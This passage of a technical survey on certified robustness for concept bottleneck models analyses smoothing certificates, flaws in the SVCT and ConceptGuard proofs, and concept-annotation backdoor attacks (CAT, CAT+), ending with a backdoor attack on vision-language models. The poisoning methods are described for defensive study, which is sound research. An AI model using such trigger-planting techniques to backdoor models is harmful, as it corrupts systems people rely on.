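| ResNet-50, latent noise of 0.3 | Dissimilar | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| DenseNet-161, latent noise of 0.3 | Similar | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| DenseNet-161, latent noise of 0.3 | Dissimilar | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| DenseNet-161, ten concept flips | Similar | 14.1% | 22.2% |
| DenseNet-161, ten concept flips | Dissimilar | 35.5% | 38.4% |

Under latent noise, labels changed at least ten times as often with similar classes as with dissimilar ones, while the bottleneck changed the rate by only a few percentage points. This fits the separation limit, since closer classes leave less room for a robust boundary. With ten concepts flipped, however, the dissimilar classes were less stable.

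Zhang and colleagues suggest that bottlenecks are particularly useful when classes are similar. Their ResNet-50 results under latent noise support this, but with DenseNet-161 the bottleneck made the label less stable for similar classes. The number of concepts had no consistent effect. With ten flips on the original RIVAL-10 classes, the CBM did slightly better than the ordinary model with 27 concepts and slightly worse with 36.

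### Certifying the explanation

A certificate can also cover the explanation, but we first have to define what counts as the same explanation. In the earlier smoothing example, the scores for black wing, hooked beak and red wing were 0.95, 0.80 and 0.10. With noise of standard deviation σ, every concept score stays on the same side of 0.5 for pixel changes up to 0.84σ, while the label is certified up to 1.32σ.

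An explanation that lists only the most important concepts calls for a guarantee about their ranking. The smoothing intervals provide one. If two concepts have smoothed scores a and b, with a higher than b, their order cannot change for pixel changes smaller than

σ × (Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b)) ÷ 2.

In the example, black wing and hooked beak remain the top two concepts up to 1.06σ, but their order is certified only up to 0.40σ. The guarantee is therefore much larger for a user who only needs to know which two concepts matter most.

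Hu, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis*, claim a guarantee of this kind for a model called SVCT. SVCT adds noise to the image's representation, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and passes the result to a transformer that scores the concepts. They call the model stable if no change up to size R replaces more than a chosen share of the top k concepts or alters the distribution of predicted labels by more than a set amount.

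The proof uses Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Adding noise to two inputs at most R apart produces distributions whose divergence is at most αR²/(2σ²), where α is an adjustable parameter above 1. Later processing cannot increase this divergence. Hu and colleagues calculate the smallest divergence that could push too many concepts out of the top k. If the noise keeps the divergence below that value, they conclude that the ranking is stable.

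That conclusion requires the concept scores to be probabilities. The first part of the proof limits how much the distribution of the model's random output can change, but the second part treats the concept scores as if they were that distribution. SVCT's scores are weighted sums of image features, so they can be negative and need not add up to 1.

The error matters because rescaling the scores changes the claimed radius. Suppose two concepts have scores of 2/3 and 1/3, and α is 2. The formula guarantees that the top concept stays the same for changes up to 0.32σ. Multiplying both scores by ten leaves the ranking unchanged for every image, but raises the claimed radius to 2.17σ.

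One could repair the proof by converting the scores for each noisy copy into positive numbers that sum to 1, then averaging them over the copies. Each average would be the probability of picking that concept at random, so the divergence limit would apply to it. One would still have to allow for sampling error. For averages of 2/3 and 1/3, the repaired proof gives at most 0.34σ for any choice of α, while the interval formula gives 0.43σ.

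The table shows how far the concept scores moved in Hu and colleagues' experiments, relative to their original length, when an attack could change each pixel by up to 10/255. The second column gives results for a CBM that learns its concepts without human labels, and the third for SVCT's transformer without the noise and denoising.

| Images | Label-free CBM | Without smoothing | SVCT |
|---|---|---|---|
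| Skin lesions | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Blood cells | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Retina scans | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

SVCT's concept scores changed least on all four datasets, though on CT scans they changed only slightly less than the label-free CBM's. Its accuracy under attack was also two to five percentage points higher than without smoothing. But the theorem is about the ranking of the concepts, and the experiment measured changes in their scores. A standard attack on the label is also a weak test of the concepts, as the first row of the erasure results showed.

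Even a corrected theorem would not cover these attacks. The noise had a standard deviation σ of 8/255. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by that amount gives an L2 change of 388σ, hundreds of times larger than the radii in the examples above.

Much of the measured stability comes from the denoiser rather than the noise that the proof depends on. For blood cells, the denoiser alone reduced the movement of the concept scores from 0.81 to 0.50, and adding noise barely changed it (0.51). For skin lesions, however, the noise reduced the movement from 0.33 to 0.17.

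SVCT also passes image features directly to its final layer alongside the concepts. As with the hybrid models described earlier, the diagnosis could therefore depend very little on the concepts, even if the list of concepts is perfectly stable.

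## Can a guarantee cover poisoned concept labels?

A guarantee can cover false concept annotations in the training data if the attacker does not change the class labels. The first published attack that falsifies concept annotations also changes the class labels. The proof for ConceptGuard, a defence against this attack, holds only if the poisoned model is compared with a model trained on data that is already mislabelled.

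### Hiding a trigger among the concepts

A backdoor attack alters the training data so that a hidden pattern, the trigger, later makes the model give an answer the attacker chose. Suppose an attacker takes training photographs of various birds, marks each as having olive eyes and a striped belly, and relabels it as a raven. The head learns to predict "raven" whenever the concept vector contains this combination, but it still classifies most other birds as before.

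*Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an attack called CAT that chooses its trigger automatically. It uses a simple linear classifier to find the concepts that matter least for recognising the target class, since changes to these are harder to notice. If most concepts in the dataset are absent, CAT marks all the trigger concepts as present; otherwise it marks them all as absent. A stronger version, CAT+, builds the trigger one concept at a time, each time choosing the change most strongly associated with the target class.

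*Guarding the Gate* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a second paper from the same group, tested both versions. The group altered 5% of the training images in the bird dataset, using a trigger of 20 concepts. When the trigger was present, CAT made the model predict the target species for 45% of test images of other species, and CAT+ for 90%. Accuracy without the trigger fell only from 81.7% to between 78% and 79%.

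Lai and colleagues argue that such attacks are hard to detect because bird annotations are numerous and often wrong. *Birds look like cars* (2025) argues instead that backdoors could be easier to find in a CBM because people can compare its named concepts with the image. Counting the class labels would be enough to detect the attack as tested. With 200 species, 5% of the training set equals the number of images for ten average species. CAT gives all of these images the same label, so the target species ends up with about 11 times its usual share. Altering only 2% of the images would still give it about five times its usual share, and at that rate CAT+ succeeded 72% of the time.

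### One vote for each group of concepts

Lai and colleagues propose ConceptGuard in the second paper. It groups concepts that have similar names, trains a separate model with its own image network for each group, and predicts the species that gets the most votes.

Suppose seven groups vote 5 to 2 for species A over species B. A trigger that lies within one group can change one vote, which leaves A ahead by 4 to 3. A trigger that reaches two groups can change two votes, and then B wins by 4 to 3. Each corrupted group can take a vote from the winner and give it to a rival, so it reduces the gap by at most two. Since t trigger concepts lie in at most t groups, the label is safe if

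number of trigger concepts ≤ (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) ÷ 2.

(If the runner-up would win a tie, one must first subtract 1 from the gap.)

The proof assumes that every concept belongs to exactly one group and that the attacker cannot change the grouping. Grouping concepts by name works as long as the attacker can't rename them. The defender doesn't need to know which concepts form the trigger or which groups contain them. Lai and colleagues write that each trigger concept belongs to a different group, but this is just the worst case. If several trigger concepts share a group, they corrupt fewer groups and the bound still holds.

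Training must also be repeatable, because a model in an uncorrupted group might otherwise change its vote if the random seed changed. ConceptGuard's theorem omits this condition and allows any training algorithm. *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) proved almost the same theorem a year earlier for text classifiers, with groups of words instead of concepts, and it fixes the seed.

Both papers also give a tighter bound for a whole test set. Suppose three groups classify three birds, each by a vote of 2 to 1, and a different group is wrong about each bird. Taken separately, none of the birds has a certificate against one corrupted group. But the trigger corrupts the same group for all three. Whichever group that is, it was already wrong about one of the birds, and that bird keeps its two correct votes. The certified accuracy is therefore one in three instead of zero. (ConceptGuard's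 pseudocode for this calculation divides by the number of test images once for every possible set of corrupted groups, so running it as printed would give a figure close to zero.)

### Wrong class labels reach every group

ConceptGuard divides the concepts among the groups but gives every group all the class labels. A crow relabelled as a raven is therefore mislabelled in every group, including those without a trigger concept.

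This can break the guarantee. Suppose each group's model finds the training images that match the test image on that group's concepts, then predicts the most common species among them. In all seven groups, the matches are 10 ravens and 9 crows. The vote is 7 to 0 for raven, so by the formula, the prediction tolerates a trigger of three concepts.

Now an attacker adds a one-concept trigger to two of the ravens and relabels them as crows. In the six groups without the trigger concept, the matches become 8 ravens and 11 crows. All six groups vote for crow, and the prediction changes.

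The theorem compares the poisoned model with one trained on a reference dataset, D(φ), which Lai and colleagues describe as the original dataset without any trigger. If that means the correctly labelled data, the example shows that the theorem is false. For attacks that change labels, Pei and colleagues instead use the clean dataset with the attacker's share of examples relabelled as the target class, but with no trigger added. If these are the same examples that the attacker relabelled, the reference and poisoned datasets differ only in the trigger, and the proof works.

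With this reference dataset, all seven groups in the example vote for crow even without a trigger. This prediction is wrong, but the theorem still correctly guarantees that no trigger of up to three concepts will change it.

The corrected guarantee can still be useful, because it rules out any additional harm from the trigger. In the bird tests, the poisoned models remained fairly accurate without the trigger, which suggests the wrong labels did limited damage by themselves.

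A defender who has only the poisoned data can't train the reference models, but can apply the formula to the actual models' votes instead. This works because, if the actual models vote 5 to 2 and the trigger lies within one group, the reference models must have voted for the same species by at least 4 to 3.

None of this matters in a clean-label attack. The attacker alters only the concepts of images that already belong to the target class, so the reference dataset is the clean data. But Lai and colleagues tested ConceptGuard against attacks that relabel images from other classes.

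### The tested triggers are too large to certify

Lai and colleagues define certified accuracy for ConceptGuard but report no values for it. They describe the measured fall in attack success as a certified guarantee, although their theorem covers none of the attacks they tested. Their triggers contained 12 to 23 concepts, and even a unanimous vote among ten groups certifies robustness only to triggers of at most five concepts, so their formula gives a certified accuracy of zero at the tested sizes.

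The table shows how often the attacks succeeded when they altered 5% of the training images. The animal photographs come from AwA2, the dataset in CARE's main test. The triggers had 20 concepts for birds and 17 for animals. The second column gives the largest trigger that a unanimous vote could certify. (With an even number of groups, it is one higher for the class that wins every tie.)

| Groups | Largest certifiable trigger | Birds, CAT | Birds, CAT+ | Animals, CAT | Animals, CAT+ |
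|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 44.7% | 89.7% | 48.2% | 63.8% |
| 3 | 1 | 30.8% | 42.8% | 28.8% | 57.6% |
| 4 | 1 | 11.6% | 17.2% | 48.8% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 2 | 26.0% | 16.6% | 10.5% | 67.5% |
| 6 | 2 | 23.8% | 20.1% | 13.7% | 9.2% |
| 7 | 3 | 15.4% | 24.5% | 17.7% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 4 | 10.2% | 19.3% | 3.7% | 5.2% |

ConceptGuard usually made the attacks much less successful. But with five groups, CAT+ succeeded more often on animals than it did with no defence, and with four groups CAT also succeeded slightly more often, possibly because the result depends on how the trigger happens to be divided among the groups. If the bird concepts were split into four equal groups and the trigger concepts were chosen at random, a trigger of 20 concepts would reach all four groups more than 99% of the time, leaving no uncorrupted group to outvote the others.

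The model may also be wrong when an attack fails, because it may choose a species that is neither the correct one nor the attacker's target. Lai and colleagues report accuracy only without the trigger, so their results don't show how often ConceptGuard recovers the right label when the trigger is present.

With no attack, accuracy rose from 81.7% to 83.0% when the bird concepts were divided into four groups, and from 90.5% to 91.3% when the animal concepts were divided into six. The individual models averaged only 78.8% and 89.3%, but voting more than made up for this. However, ConceptGuard used four or six networks where the ordinary model used one, and training compute grows roughly in proportion. A fairer comparison would use an ensemble of the same number of ordinary CBMs.

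After the attacks, ConceptGuard's accuracy on clean bird images was about 79%, about the same as without the defence. For animal images, Lai and colleagues report 91.2% in one table and 90.2% in another for the same setting, both higher than the undefended models' 88%.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, report certified accuracy for a method of this kind. They divide the input features among the models, and their main guarantee assumes correct labels. On a table of weather data, 11 models had a certified accuracy of 78.9% against changes to one feature, 42.5% against four and 19.4% against five. Using 31 models extended the guarantee to 12 features, the size of the smallest trigger in the ConceptGuard tests, but certified accuracy against 12 changes was only 3.0%. Certified accuracy against one change fell to 61.9%, because each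 model had fewer features.

### Dividing the class labels too

To cover wrong class labels, Hammoudeh and Lowd also divide the training examples, so that each model learns from its own features and examples. A changed label then affects at most one vote. The prediction stays the same as that of a model trained on correctly labelled data if the total number of altered features and changed labels is at most half the vote gap.

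This wouldn't stop CAT at the rates tested. If the training set contains half of the bird photographs, poisoning 5% of it changes the labels of about 295 images. ConceptGuard uses 116 bird concepts, so there can be at most 116 groups, and even a unanimous vote would tolerate only 57 or 58 changes in total. With 116 groups, each model would also have to tell 200 species apart using one concept and about 50 images.

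Hammoudeh and Lowd propose a less wasteful version in which each model trains on its own features from every example but uses the labels for only its share of the examples. This gives each model more data, but the guarantee is the same, so 295 changed labels would still be far too many for it to cover.

By contrast, false concept annotations are easy to defend against when the class labels are correct, because a trigger concept corrupts only one group, however many training images the attacker adds it to.

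### Changes to the image

These guarantees also cover changes to the concept scores at test time. A user who overwrites one score can change only one group's vote, which cannot overturn a 5 to 2 majority. If an attacker has already poisoned a concept in another group, the two changes together can reverse the result.

These guarantees don't cover changes to the image. In ConceptGuard, every group's network receives the whole photograph, so one change to the pixels could alter all seven votes. A conventional backdoor attack, which adds a small mark to the training images and changes their labels, could also alter all of them. Protecting against pixel changes at test time would require a separate certificate for the image networks, such as one based on smoothing or a known Lipschitz constant.

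The proof also assumes that the defender controls training. In *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025), the attacker trains the model, which takes images and produces text. The attacker adds a concept layer and manipulates its activations during training to cause errors on unseen classes. The finished model doesn't include this layer, so a defender who receives it has no concept scores to inspect or divide into groups.
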